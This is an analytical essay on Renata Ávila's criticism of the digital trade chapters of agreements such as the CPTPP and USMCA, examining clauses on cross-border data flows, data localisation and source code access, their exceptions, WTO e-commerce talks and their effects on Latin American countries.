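# Renata Ávila's critique of digital trade rules and free data flows

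## Renata Ávila and the rules she criticises

Renata Ávila is a Guatemalan human rights and technology lawyer who heads the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for open data and open access to research. She argues that the digital chapters of trade agreements protect the position of large technology firms, and that poorer countries that sign them give up much of their power to regulate those firms or build their own data and AI capacity. In a 2022 working paper, *Por una transición digital incluyente y justa, desde Latinoamérica al mundo*, she describes a complex web of trade treaties that protects big corporations and exposes any state that breaks the rules to serious consequences.

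Ávila came to the subject through intellectual property, a field in which trade agreements had been reshaping national laws since the 1990s. She holds a master's degree in it from the University of Turin, according to the CNRS Center for Internet and Society, the French research centre where she is an associate. She then co-led a campaign for human rights online with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, which reached up to 70 jurisdictions. While working at the Web Foundation, which Berners-Lee co-founded, she wrote *A new digital trade agenda* with Burcu Kilic of the American consumer group Public Citizen. The article warned against opening e-commerce negotiations at the World Trade Organization (WTO) (Kilic and Ávila, 2017). Ávila's covering email, which a reader forwarded to an Internet Society mailing list as *Worth a glance. A new digital trade agenda* (2017), presents the article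 as the two women's personal work, so it should not be attributed to the foundation.

In January 2019, when Barcelona's city website published the profile *Renata Ávila Pinto* (2019), she was running Ciudadanía Inteligente, a Chilean foundation that works on transparency and citizen participation. Chile was then debating whether to ratify one of the agreements she criticises. She has led the Open Knowledge Foundation since October 2021. Its newsletter *A shift in how knowledge is shared* (2026) reports that in November 2026 she helped close a United Nations working group on data governance. The idea behind her work is "digital colonialism", her term for the control of poorer countries' digital infrastructure, data and rules by foreign firms and states. The Berlin conference re:publica (2026) dates her writing on it to 2013, before the trade campaign.

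### How a trade agreement binds a government

Digital trade rules are the parts of trade agreements that cover e-commerce, data, software and digital services. In most of them, governments promise each other not to pass certain kinds of law, and few concern tariffs.

Governments enforce trade agreements against each other, and an agreement does not strike down a national law the way a constitutional court can. Suppose Canada thinks a Chilean data law breaks an agreement to which both belong. The Canadian government, not the company that lost business, asks Chile for consultations and then for a panel to hear the case. If the panel sides with Canada and Chile keeps its law, Canada may withdraw trade benefits of similar value, for instance by putting tariffs back on Chilean fruit. (Foreign investors can sometimes sue a government directly, but they do so under separate investment chapters.)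 Fruit growers can therefore lose sales because of a data law, and ministers know this when they draft one. Ávila, writing about government contracts, describes the constant threat of trade disputes worth millions.

A treaty promise is also harder to undo than a law. A parliament can repeal a law with a vote, but to drop one clause of a trade agreement, a government needs its partners' consent or must leave the whole agreement and lose the tariff cuts too. Critics call this lock-in because the commitments keep today's rules, and with them today's market leaders, in place. The government loses policy space, the freedom to choose its own laws and industrial policy after it has signed. Governments do publish their own interpretations of their commitments, as Canada did in the Canada Gazette (2020), but a dispute panel does not have to follow them.

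The countries that a trade rule binds depend on where it was negotiated. WTO rules cover all members, 164 countries at the time of the 2017 article, so new ones are very hard to agree. In *Eleventh World Trade Organization Ministerial Conference*, the UN Economic Commission for Africa points to the ministers' 2015 declaration, under which all members would have to agree before WTO-wide negotiations on a new issue could start. The WTO's 1998 work programme on e-commerce provides only for discussions. In 2019 some members began the Joint Statement Initiative, an e-commerce negotiation without a mandate from the rest. It produced an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which covers basics such as the legal validity of electronic contracts. The Japan Economic Foundation dates the agreement's interim arrangements to March 2026.

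The rules that trouble Ávila most are in regional agreements, which bind only their signatories and go much further. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, finds that trade law on data is growing mainly outside the WTO. Two agreements set the pattern. The United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) in 2017, and the eleven remaining countries, including Chile, Mexico and Peru, turned it into the CPTPP, which Chileans know as the TPP-11. They kept its e-commerce chapter unchanged. The United States, Mexico and Canada then put a tougher version in their own agreement, the USMCA (T-MEC in Mexico, CUSMA in Canada).

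An older commitment, the WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, does concern tariffs. Members first agreed in 1998 not to charge import duty on things that arrive over a network, such as a downloaded program or a streamed film. The moratorium was temporary, and ministers had to keep renewing it. CPTPP and USMCA members made it a standing obligation among themselves but kept the right to charge internal taxes on the same products.

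### Data flows, local servers and source code

Article 14.11 of the CPTPP, in the chapter *Electronic Commerce*, requires each member to allow the transfer of information across borders, including personal information, when a "covered person" needs it for its business. A covered person is, roughly, an investor or a service company from a member country. Financial institutions are excluded and have their own chapter. If a fitness app from Vancouver has users in Santiago, for example, Chile must let the company send their heart-rate records to Canada for analysis, unless an exception applies. The corresponding clause in the USMCA, Article 19.11 in the chapter *Digital Trade*, is worded more strictly, providing that no government may "prohibit or restrict" such a transfer. The CPTPP article also begins by recognising that each country may have its own regulatory requirements for data transfers,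 which the USMCA article does not.

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country. It differs from a ban on transfers, because a government could let a company send its records anywhere and still require it to keep a copy at home. Under Article 14.13 of the CPTPP, members may not, subject to exceptions, require a company to use or locate computing facilities in their territory as a condition for doing business there. USMCA Article 19.12 has the same ban in almost the same words. For example, Mexico cannot require a Texan online tutoring service to rent servers in Mexico before it takes on Mexican pupils.

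Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it, and anyone who has it can study how the program works or copy it. CPTPP Article 14.17 and USMCA Article 19.16 bar a government from demanding access to the source code of software owned by someone from another member country as a condition for its import, distribution, sale or use. Both articles also cover products that contain software, which now include cars, tractors and washing machines. To let independent mechanics fix a tractor, a government may need the manufacturer to share its code and diagnostic tools. *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab*, published in the Canadian magazine Monitor, warns that the USMCA could undermine such "right to repair" laws.

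The two versions of the source code clause differ more than the wording of the basic ban suggests. The CPTPP article covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, so a government can ask to see the code that runs its power grid. It also lets governments order changes to code that breaks a lawful regulation, and lets companies agree to hand over code in commercial contracts. The USMCA has neither limit on scope. It also covers algorithms "expressed in that source code" and defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. This definition includes the method a program uses to rank job applicants or set a price.

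The USMCA, however, gives authorities a right of access to source code that the CPTPP lacks. A regulator or court may require a company to preserve its code or algorithm and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. This plainly covers an order to a lender's software supplier in a discrimination case. A law requiring every supplier to file its code with a regulator before selling anything fits much less easily, because there is no specific case yet. The right belongs to authorities, so it is of little use to the mechanic with the tractor or to a university team that wants to audit a hiring program.

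### How much room the exceptions leave

None of these bans is absolute. In the CPTPP, the data flow and localisation clauses each have an exception that lets a government break the rule to achieve "a legitimate public policy objective" if it meets two conditions. It must not apply the measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or to a disguised restriction on trade. It also must not restrict transfers, or the choice of where to put servers, more than the objective requires.

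A health ministry that wanted patient records from private clinics to stay in the country could easily defend privacy as its objective. It would also have to apply the rule equally to local and foreign clinics, and be ready to explain why a milder measure, such as compulsory encryption, would not be enough. An economics ministry might want the same records kept in the country so that local start-ups could train AI models on them. It could try to use the exception, since neither chapter defines a legitimate objective, but a measure designed to give local firms an advantage over foreign ones is close to what the ban on disguised restrictions is meant to prevent. Ávila's complaint covers both kinds of policy, though the exception as written is much more useful to a privacy regulator than to an industrial planner.

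Even the privacy regulator may have less room to act than it seems. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations*, a study of Canada's case, concludes that the country's commitments under the two agreements could defeat data protection policies it might want later. Canada is rich and has plenty of trade lawyers, so a poorer country is unlikely to find the test easier.

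The USMCA is stricter here too. It keeps the public policy exception for data flows but requires measures to be "necessary". Under a footnote, a measure fails this test if it treats transfers differently solely because they cross a border, in a way that puts foreign service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. The USMCA has no public policy exception for localisation. It also has no equivalent of the CPTPP paragraph that protects laws a country listed as reservations when it signed. That paragraph applies to the CPTPP's data flow and localisation clauses but not its source code clause.

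A government that wants to require local servers under the USMCA must therefore rely on the general exceptions, which apply across much of the agreement. These come from the WTO's services treaty and allow measures necessary to protect public morals, or life and health, or to enforce otherwise lawful rules on matters such as privacy. The CPTPP has the same list. Both agreements also have a security exception for measures that a country considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. Governments can use these exceptions, but only for laws that serve one of the listed aims, which do not include building a data centre industry.

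The broadest limits on the two chapters are in their opening articles, which the debate tends to overlook. Neither chapter applies to government procurement. Neither applies to information that a government holds or processes, or that someone else processes on its behalf, with a small exception in the USMCA for the publication of open data. Kilic and Israel, in *TPP ecommerce chapter analysis*, give the example of health data that governments collect. A ministry can therefore require local storage in its own cloud contract without breaking the digital chapter, though separate procurement chapters may bind it in other ways. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists as reported, but not confirmed, that Canada has floated a "sovereign cloud" for government data on this basis.

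Governments can also fund their own AI firms if they can afford to. Both chapters forbid members to treat foreign digital products worse than similar domestic ones, but that rule does not apply to subsidies, grants or state-backed loans. Many of the countries Ávila has in mind cannot afford such funding, and the clauses restrict the cheaper tools, such as a local storage requirement.

### Why governments sign

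Supporters of these rules argue first that they keep costs down for small companies. A small company that sells an online service in ten countries can run it from one data centre, unless each country requires a local server. A ten-person firm often cannot absorb that expense as Google can, so on this view a localisation law protects the giants better than any treaty does. Canada's trade ministry makes the general case in *What does the CPTPP mean for electronic commerce?*, where it promises help for "businesses of all sizes" and lists the ban on compulsory local servers among the benefits. In a UN study, *The Latin American regulatory environment for digital trade*, Ferencz, Loria Obando and Mulder (2022) found large differences between 13 countries in their barriers to digital services, and concluded that a more harmonised and adequate legal framework could raise confidence and therefore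 trade. This offers the supporters some evidence from Latin America, although harmonised rules need not be the ones Ávila criticises.

Supporters of the source code clause argue that it protects trade secrets. A software company's code may be the most valuable thing it owns, and a government that demands a copy could pass it to a local competitor. In *Electronic commerce*, a fact sheet on the TPP, Australia's foreign ministry assured the country's software suppliers that they would not have to hand over valuable code to sell in member countries. The Internet Association, in *USMCA supercharging digital trade for American businesses and workers*, wrote that some countries force companies to disclose code or encryption keys as a condition of market access. The association lobbied for the large American internet companies, so its support for the clause fits Ávila's account of who gains, but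 the risk it describes is also real for small exporters.

Another concern is disguised protectionism. Governments rarely admit that a law exists to help a local company, and cite privacy or security instead. The exceptions give other countries a way to test that explanation without interfering with honest regulation. According to *Going Trans-Pacific*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Lexpert, governments keep the right to regulate digital trade as long as they do not discriminate. Its examples of Canadian companies that would benefit included Shopify and Constellation Software, both already established companies.

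Supporters can also question how much a country gives up when it renounces localisation. Maciel argues that hosting servers domestically does not necessarily create value or a local digital industry unless the government also changes how digital markets distribute the gains, for example through competition policy. A foreign company can own the local data centre and keep the profits and the data. But Maciel also describes digital wealth as increasingly concentrated in a few countries and corporations, which is the problem Ávila began with.

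## The argument takes shape, 2017 to 2020

When Kilic and Ávila wrote *A new digital trade agenda* in 2017, the United States had just left the TPP. Talks had also stalled on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), between the United States and the European Union, and on the Trade in Services Agreement (TISA), among a group of WTO members. Kilic and Ávila (2017) therefore expected the large trading powers to return to the WTO, whose ministers were due to meet in Buenos Aires that December. The United States and other rich countries had been promoting e-commerce proposals at the WTO since July 2016, and wanted a mandate to negotiate rules for all members.

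Kilic and Ávila's first objection was that fewer companies stood to gain than in any earlier trade negotiation, and that most of them were American technology giants. They gave no figures, and others disputed the claim at the time. The Internet Governance Project (2017), an academic group that favours open digital markets, pointed to an older WTO deal that removed most tariffs on computer and telecoms equipment. Developing and emerging economies' share of trade in those goods grew rapidly between 1996 and 2015. This is good evidence that poorer countries can gain from freer trade in technology, but it concerns only tariffs on hardware. A country can benefit from cheap laptops and still lose by giving up the power to regulate data.

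They also thought poorer countries would enter the talks unprepared. Their online markets lagged in skill and competitiveness, and their trade officials knew too little about technical issues ranging from net neutrality to cybersecurity. Kilic and Ávila saw a similar problem on their own side, where digital rights groups were not ready for a technical trade negotiation, and the governments and campaigners who opposed the talks had no digital agenda of their own.

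Binding rules would then come before anyone understood the technology. This part of the argument has held up well, because ChatGPT appeared five years later and raised questions about training data that few trade negotiators had in mind in 2017. The argument favors delay more than refusal. In a companion fact sheet, *Digital Trade and Sustainable Development Goals*, the two women wrote that the unknowns justified resisting pressure to negotiate until it was clearer what the deals would mean.

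The article ends with the "data lords", the companies with enough computing power to turn data into better products through machine learning and AI. According to Kilic and Ávila, these companies wanted no privacy, competition or consumer law to get in their way. But the e-commerce chapter of the TPP, the model for much of what rich countries were proposing, does require members to have consumer protection and privacy laws. A country can, however, meet the privacy requirement just by enforcing companies' voluntary promises.

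Delay also had a drawback that the article did not anticipate because it treated the TPP as dead. In March 2018, the TPP's e-commerce chapter returned as part of the CPTPP. The CPTPP's members thus accepted the rules outside the WTO, in a forum where the African countries and India, the main opponents at the WTO, had no vote.

### What ministers decided in Buenos Aires

In *Trading away our Privacy* (2017), which openDemocracy published during the ministerial, Ávila called the promise of development through e-commerce rules a Trojan horse. She was arguing partly against other poorer countries. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kenya, Nigeria and several others had formed a group called Friends of E-Commerce for Development, which China had recently joined. Ávila thought only China among them was close to ready to negotiate rules in its own favour. She found Costa Rica's enthusiasm perplexing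 in a country that, as she described it, depended on bananas, coffee and simple medical instruments.

Her main evidence was a comparison with medicines. Developing countries, she wrote, had once accepted strict intellectual property rules in the hope of encouraging innovation, although they owned few inventions themselves. The rules then reduced their access to drugs. The comparison explains well how an industry can get its preferred rules into trade law and bind countries that mostly import its products, but it fits the harm less well. A patent keeps cheap generic drugs off the market, and a health ministry can see the effect in its budget. A data flow clause doesn't raise prices directly. It prevents a country from passing certain laws later, and that loss is much harder to measure.

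The rich countries did not get their mandate. They had wanted to change the 1998 work programme, which allows only discussions and which the Economic Commission for Africa had praised as far-sighted. African governments tabled their own draft, published by the trade law centre tralac, under which members would keep sharing national experience of building a digital industry. Digital Watch reported that the meeting ended without a joint declaration because members also could not agree on food stockholding or fisheries subsidies. On e-commerce, they settled on a two-paragraph decision. The WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2017) continues the work "based on the existing mandate" and extends the moratorium on customs duties to the next session, planned for 2019. It uses the same timetable of reviews as the African draft.

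James (2018), in *An Overview of the 11th Ministerial Conference of the WTO*, called this a heavy blow to the corporations that had hoped to lock in favourable rules. The setback was smaller than it seemed, because on the same day 71 members, accounting for about 77 per cent of global trade according to World Trade Scanner (2017), announced that they would start exploratory work towards negotiations without waiting for the rest. The signatories of the *Joint Statement on Electronic Commerce* (2017) included Brazil, Nigeria, Cambodia and Ávila's own country, Guatemala, so the split was not simply between North and South. Critics attribute the southern signatures to ignorance or the interests of local elites, but some of these governments may have judged that their exporters would gain.

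Many of those critics could not attend the meeting because Argentina's government had barred 63 civil society experts, including members of the Chilean group Derechos Digitales. The Association for Progressive Communications described the ban as unprecedented in WTO history.

### Trade law as one constraint of three

*Digital Sovereignty or Digital Colonialism?* (2018), Ávila's article for the human rights journal *Sur*, places trade within a wider theory. She argues that a few countries and their companies have three things that most developing countries lack. The first is resources, by which she means cables, servers, data, technicians and research institutions. The second is a legal order that suits them, since small countries risk legal action under national and international rules if they favour goods and services produced at home. The third is capital for experiments, whether from public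 funds or venture investors.

On this account, a government that left all its trade agreements would still have few data centres and little money to build them. Most of Ávila's examples of dependence have nothing to do with treaties. When Microsoft stopped issuing security updates for Windows XP, thousands of government systems became vulnerable, including a Latin American country's border control system. Visa, PayPal and other payment companies cut off WikiLeaks under political pressure. Facebook and Google were racing to connect people who had never been online, often in countries with weak privacy laws, and to collect their data in return.

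Ávila also describes how Brazil and Venezuela adopted policies in 2004 to move their public administrations to free software, which anyone may study and change, and how Ecuador, Uruguay and Bolivia followed. She admits that this was not enough, because the replacements needed steady funding and struggled to match the speed and quality that users expected. These problems came from a lack of resources and capital, but she writes that trade rules also make it much harder for a government to choose a more expensive local supplier or subsidise one.

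Ávila's warning about future treaties was partly wrong. She expected the TPP, TTIP and TISA to tighten the restrictions further, with little chance of reversal, but governments never concluded TTIP or TISA. The TISA talks stopped at the end of 2016 and did not resume, and in 2019 the EU's member states declared their negotiating instructions for TTIP obsolete. The 2017 article had already described both as on hold, so the Sur article overstated the danger from them. But the TPP's successor, the agreement that matters most to Ávila's region, took effect in December 2018 among the first countries to ratify it, including Mexico.

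As a legal remedy, Ávila proposed that countries amend their constitutions to bar presidents and prime ministers from making international commitments that strip the government of its power to enforce rights at home. A country would have to use such an amendment to stop a commitment before ratification, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state generally cannot cite its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Colombia's constitutional court, for example, already reviews treaties at that stage.

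Such a court would have to decide whether a particular clause removes the power to enforce a right. A data flow clause with an exception for privacy might well pass, even if a trade panel later read the exception narrowly. The remedy also protects rights but not industrial policy, which Ávila addressed through other proposals in the same article, such as state-funded research and a requirement for open standards in public purchases.

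### Who set the agenda

On 25 January 2019, in Davos, the group formed in Buenos Aires announced that it would begin negotiations, known as the Joint Statement Initiative. According to Australia's trade minister, the group had grown to 76 members with over 90 per cent of global trade. China had joined by then, but Guatemala is not on the 2019 list of signatories. India, South Africa and more than half of the WTO's members stayed out. Third World Network (2019) reported that many of them did so because they wanted to keep to the 1998 programme.

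Kilic and Ávila answered with *Opening Spaces for Digital Rights Activism* (2019), a study for Public Citizen and the Internet Policy Observatory, a research programme at the University of Pennsylvania. They argue that trade negotiators deal with digital policy because "Big Tech has succeeded in defining data as a tradeable commodity." Once a health app's records count as an input that a company moves to supply its service, rather than a private matter between patients and doctors, a privacy law that keeps them in the country becomes a trade barrier, and the government has to justify it to its trading partners.

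Opponents of the rules object to this for different reasons. Privacy International stated the privacy rights objection in a title, *Our data is not for trade*. Arora and Thapliyal (2019), in *Digital Colonialism and the World Trade Organization*, complain that rules on the TPP model assign no economic value to raw data, so poorer countries give it away and buy back the finished products. Ávila uses both arguments, but the policies they support can conflict. A government persuaded by the privacy argument would restrict local companies as firmly as foreign ones, while one persuaded by the economic argument would want local companies to have the data.

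The study's main charge is that the largest technology companies used the WTO to write rules that would stop governments from ever restraining them. Campaigners had made the same charge after Buenos Aires. In a statement carried by the Indian magazine Down To Earth, they described the proposals made since 2016 by the United States, Japan and the EU as designed for, and largely by, Big Tech. Kilic (2021), in *Shaping the Future of Multilateralism*, later called digital trade rules the industry's "end run around domestic regulations".

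Business clearly wanted the talks. The International Chamber of Commerce welcomed both the 2017 statement and the 2019 launch the same day they were announced. The proposals also matched what companies had asked for. CUTS International (2023) lists a proposed clause under which members "shall allow the cross-border transfer of information by electronic means" for business purposes, which is close to the CPTPP's wording. This makes it very likely that the industry influenced the agenda, but it does not show that companies wrote the proposals.

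Governments also had their own reasons. *Data Is Divisive*, a history of how WTO members have talked about e-commerce, credits Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, with helping to start the 2019 talks through a speech in Davos that called for worldwide data governance. As Arora and Thapliyal note, China took part but opposed unrestricted data flows and limits on data localisation, so at least one very large country would resist the clauses Ávila feared most. The United States withdrew its support for data flow rules at the WTO in 2023, a decision that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American lobby, angrily criticised in *Correcting the Record* (2024). The withdrawal is evidence that the companies controlled the agenda less firmly than Kilic and Ávila suggest.

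Kilic and Ávila proposed an "inside-outside" campaign to stop the talks. Inside, trained advocates would question negotiators, challenge weak arguments and slow the discussions. Outside, coalitions in each country would publicly pressure their governments and coordinate across borders. The model was the campaign against the 1999 WTO meeting in Seattle, which collapsed amid large protests. Kilic and Ávila stress that activists had prepared for three years, holding hundreds of private meetings that never made the news.

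Kilic's career offers some support for working from the inside. Her Public Citizen profile reports that a former Mexican negotiator publicly credited her with some of the TPP's positive outcomes. Public Citizen has an interest in repeating the compliment, but it came from someone on the other side of the talks. Her success also differed from the one in the study, because she had improved a text that governments went on to sign, while the 2019 campaign aimed to prevent one. Advocates who openly want to slow a negotiation may find it harder to get the meetings they need. After the expulsions in Buenos Aires, they could not even assume they would be allowed into the venue.

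### The city and its cloud provider

By 2020 Ávila had moved trade to the centre of her theory. In *Against Digital Colonialism*, a paper for the British think tank Autonomy, she calls trade agreements the preferred vehicle of digital colonisation. This is a stronger claim than the one in Sur, where trade law was part of one constraint among three, and it is hard to reconcile with where the companies had succeeded. Google and Facebook became dominant in Brazil and Argentina, which never joined the CPTPP, through free services and early investment. A treaty did not create that dominance, but one can make it harder to challenge afterwards, which is a good reason to worry about lock-in.

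In the paper, Ávila warns that the treaties' terms could stop a city from hiring a local cloud provider. The digital chapters exclude government procurement, so if a mayor wanted a company from the region to host the city's school and tax records, the city's lawyers would have to check the procurement chapter, if the country has accepted one.

Procurement chapters generally cover only the public bodies that each government lists, and only contracts above a certain value. If the city is not listed or the contract is small, the treaty leaves the mayor free to choose. If the chapter applies, the city must let suppliers from the other member countries compete on equal terms and may not reserve the contract for a local company, though it may still hire one that makes the best offer. It can also set security standards for all bidders, but a foreign company with servers in the country may meet them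 just as easily.

Ávila's example therefore holds only for some cities and some contracts, and because of a different chapter from the ones she usually criticises. Her version in the Sur article is harder to defend. She writes there that a government faces severe penalties if it replaces a foreign provider with a national one that might charge less. A rule of equal treatment does not forbid that, though breaking an existing contract early may well be expensive. She also names an obstacle that could affect the mayor even without a treaty: procurement rules, increasingly uniform from country to country, that generally favour the lowest bid. A young local company rarely beats Amazon or Microsoft on price. Where the rule comes from national law, parliament can change it.

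## The clause-by-clause case for Latin America, 2021 to 2022

In 2021 and 2022 Ávila applied her argument to Latin America and to particular treaty clauses. Her 2021 paper for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to Germany's Green party, called for a "digital new deal" for the region. In *Navigating the Digital Divide*, Morosini, Tasquetto and Maciel (2024) cite her 2021 work and a UN report to support the point that Latin America's own technology companies handle data much as the American giants do. This suggests that local ownership alone would not protect people's data.

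Ávila made her fuller case in a working paper published in October 2022 with Fundación Carolina, a Spanish foundation for cooperation with Latin America, and the charity Oxfam Intermón. She describes two possible futures for the region, a dystopia and a utopia. In the dystopia, lobbyists write the technology laws, governments use AI to monitor the poor, and trade treaties leave neighbouring countries with incompatible rules. A table in this part of the paper lists ten aims of a new generation of trade treaties and what each would lead to. Ávila adapted it from a 2020 article by Azmeh, Foster and Echavarri on the campaign for free digital trade, and added her own comments. The consequences listed are warnings about what could happen if the most powerful countries got their way, not findings about any actual country.

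The row closest to her general argument concerns sovereignty. China and Europe both want control over technologies with a public function, and Ávila fears that treaties will reserve this control for powerful countries while smaller ones have to keep their markets open. Several other rows match clauses already in force, such as the ban on customs duties for downloads and a USMCA article that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Some rows go further than the treaties, such as the one listing a ban on digital taxes, since the CPTPP and USMCA let members charge internal taxes on digital products. The encryption row appears to be backwards. Ávila lists weaker encryption as a consequence of a ban on restricting encryption, but such a ban would help prevent it.

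### Keeping data for local use

The first of Ávila's two central claims is that free data flows would stop small countries from keeping data for their own use. She treats data as a raw material. In the dystopia she describes, gig-work platforms have exclusive use of the data they collect, which, along with other advantages, lets them drive many small local firms out of business. She argues that rich economies push for free data flows so that they can profit from the data, and ignore what the country of origin loses by not keeping it to itself.

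Ávila is largely right about the law. Suppose Peru wanted to reserve data on Lima's traffic for Peruvian start-ups. Under the data flow clause, Peru could not stop a Canadian delivery company from sending its records to Toronto, and the public policy exception offers little protection to a measure meant to favour local firms. Such measures are hard to defend. When the EU and Japan challenged Brazil's tax breaks for computer and telecoms equipment made in the country, Brazil argued that the tax breaks would bring more people online and so protect public morals. According to Morosini and colleagues, the WTO panel accepted that digital inclusion could be a question of public morals but found that the programme failed the necessity test. The case concerned goods, but the general exceptions in the CPTPP and USMCA use much the same test.

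The economic argument is less convincing, because data can be in two places at once. Sending the company's records to Toronto doesn't take a copy away from the start-ups in Lima, which never had one. Morosini and colleagues give other reasons why developing countries generate so much data and can use so little of it, including the pull of the largest platforms and intellectual property laws that let companies keep others out. If Peru banned the transfer, the records would stay in Lima, but the company would still control them. The government would have to order the company to share them before local firms could use them. Neither the data flow clause nor the localisation clause itself forbids such an order, though the company could object that it gives away trade secrets.

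Governments also need foreign-held data for police work. *Revisión del Capítulo 19 del T-MEC sobre Comercio Digital* (Ackerman and Neubauer, 2026), a study from Mexico's national university, UNAM, points out that Mexican investigators depend on legal assistance treaties to get evidence from American platforms. A request often takes more than a year, while intimate images can spread within hours. The study is advocacy, written with feminist activists and lawyers, and some of its figures need care. It counts 100.2 million Mexicans with data on American servers, but puts the number of internet users in Mexico at about 93 million. Still, it identifies the practical problem well. Investigators need access to data, which a server in Mexico does not guarantee, and the study's proposed amendment focuses on making foreign platforms answer to Mexican courts and respond quickly to official requests.

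### Seeing the code

Ávila's second central claim is that limits on access to source code and on audits of algorithms would make it harder to find discrimination and security flaws. In the dystopia, people harmed by biased systems struggle to prove the bias in court because nobody outside the company can examine the software. As a real example, she writes that in many Latin American countries private companies supply electronic voting software whose code only the buyer can audit. This is a serious problem, but it has little to do with the source code clause. The digital chapters exclude government procurement, so an election authority could require open code as a condition of buying the software.

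*Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022), a legal study in Ávila's references, supports the claim better. It is not wholly independent of Ávila's circle, since Irion received a small grant from a group managed by Public Citizen, where Kilic worked. Irion observes that the treaties do not define "source code". She argues that the term's ordinary meaning covers an algorithm once it exists as code, so the CPTPP may protect algorithms without mentioning them. The exceptions for regulators apply case by case and after the event, so a law requiring every high-risk AI system to pass a code review before sale would conflict with the clause. The government would have to defend the law under the general exceptions, where it bears the burden of proof, and the lack of agreed international standards on governing algorithms would make it more likely to lose.

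Irion also argues that the clause protects a program's interfaces, through which other software sends it inputs and receives outputs, because programmers write these in source code too. On this reading, a government could not require platforms to open an interface to researchers. The argument goes too far, because an order to let researchers use an interface is different from an order to hand over the source code behind it. A restaurant's website, for example, can display a Google map without the restaurant's owner seeing Google's code.

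Ackerman and Neubauer make three objections to the USMCA exception that gives regulators access to code and algorithms. They say it covers only specific cases, so Mexico could examine an algorithm after it had done harm but not before. They also object that a footnote preserves the code's status as a trade secret, which companies use to delay access, and that the treaty defines "algorithm" so broadly that platforms can present almost any transparency rule as a demand for one. The first objection is well grounded in the text, although a regulator could reply that the article also mentions "inspection" and "examination", and that reviewing one product before approval is a specific examination. The other two depend on how companies behave, and Ackerman and Neubauer cite no order that a company has resisted on these grounds, so their conclusion that the exception does not work goes further than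 their evidence.

The clause may influence laws even if no country brings a dispute. Irion later obtained internal European Commission documents. According to the news report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, they show that a digital trade agreement led the EU to restrict outside access to code in its planned AI law. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) describes similar difficulties for Britain, where private bodies may need to audit AI systems before they go on sale. If well-staffed governments face these difficulties, Ávila's concern for smaller ones is reasonable.

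But many audits do not need the code, as both Irion and the UNAM study acknowledge. A labour inspector can send a hiring program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. This test can detect discrimination but may not explain it. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, road tests first exposed the excess pollution, and American academics later found the section of the software responsible. Ávila's claim is too strong for detecting discrimination. It is more convincing for security flaws, which outside tests can easily miss, and for preventing harm, because a regulator that may open the code only in specific cases cannot routinely check every system before its release.

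### Mexico, Chile and their neighbours

Ávila counts Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay as the region's digital leaders, and writes that Mexico and Chile have the least room to act. The ranking is right, but her reasons for Chile are odd because she leaves out the CPTPP, which Chile's Senate approved the same month her paper appeared and which took effect there in February 2023. She cites Chile's treaties with the EU and Canada, and the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile signed with New Zealand and Singapore in 2020. According to Ávila, DEPA obliges Chile to allow free data flows, treat foreign digital products equally and give up localisation.

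DEPA is much weaker than this suggests. Its data flow article opens with the words "The Parties affirm their level of commitments" (reproduced in Canales, 2023, *Comparative analysis EU-Chile modernized trade agreement on digital trade*), so the members are restating what they have promised elsewhere. An annex excludes the articles on data flows, localisation and equal treatment of digital products from the agreement's dispute procedure. If Chile broke one of these articles, New Zealand could not bring a case under DEPA and would have to use another agreement, such as the CPTPP. Irion notes that DEPA also has no source code clause.

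Outside the group of leaders, Peru has made the same CPTPP commitments as Chile. Colombia is not in the CPTPP, but it accepted rules on data flows and localisation through the Pacific Alliance, a trade bloc with Chile, Mexico and Peru. That bloc's agreement has no source code clause. Ávila considers the digital future of the poorest group, which includes Central America, the most compromised, but her evidence there concerns intellectual property. Central America has given up much less on data. According to Morosini and colleagues, the e-commerce chapter of its agreement with the United States has substantive rules only on tariffs and equal treatment of digital products.

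An argument about American companies also depends on which countries Mexico and Chile made their promises to. Morosini and colleagues point out that most Latin American countries have no binding commitments to the United States or China on data flows, localisation or source code. Chile made its CPTPP promises to countries such as Canada and Japan, and the United States cannot enforce them. An American company may be able to claim protection through a subsidiary in a member country, but that country's government would have to take up the case. Mexico made its USMCA promises directly to the United States, so it has the least room to regulate.

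### Europe as champion and judge

The EU's own rules do not fit Ávila's dystopia, in which the EU promotes a free, unconditional and unregulated flow of personal data. Its data protection law, the GDPR, sets conditions on sending personal data abroad, and in 2018 the European Commission introduced model clauses to protect those conditions in trade agreements. The updated agreement between the EU and Chile, concluded two months after Ávila's paper, lets each side take whatever privacy measures "it deems appropriate", including rules on transfers. Under the CPTPP, Chile would have to show that such a measure restricted data no more than necessary, so a Chilean privacy regulator has more freedom in regulating a Spanish company than a Canadian one.

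She is more accurate about other kinds of data. The EU–Chile agreement bans several forms of localisation, and the freedom to protect privacy would not help a government that wanted soil readings from farm machinery to stay in the country. A separate article recognises a right to regulate. However, Canales finds the agreement's ban on demanding source code even broader than the CPTPP's, because it is not limited to mass-market software.

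Ávila also calls it undeniably colonial that the Commission alone decides whether another country's privacy law is good enough for Europeans' data to go there freely. She still considers the GDPR the best law of its kind. By late 2024, the Commission had approved only Argentina and Uruguay in Latin America. Her complaint is compatible with her criticism of free data flows if Europe wants other people's data to arrive freely while it controls how its own data leaves. But the EU–Chile agreement gives Chile the same right to set conditions, so the inequality comes from market size. A Chilean software firm may lose European customers without the Commission's approval, while few European firms would notice if Chile withheld its approval from Europe.

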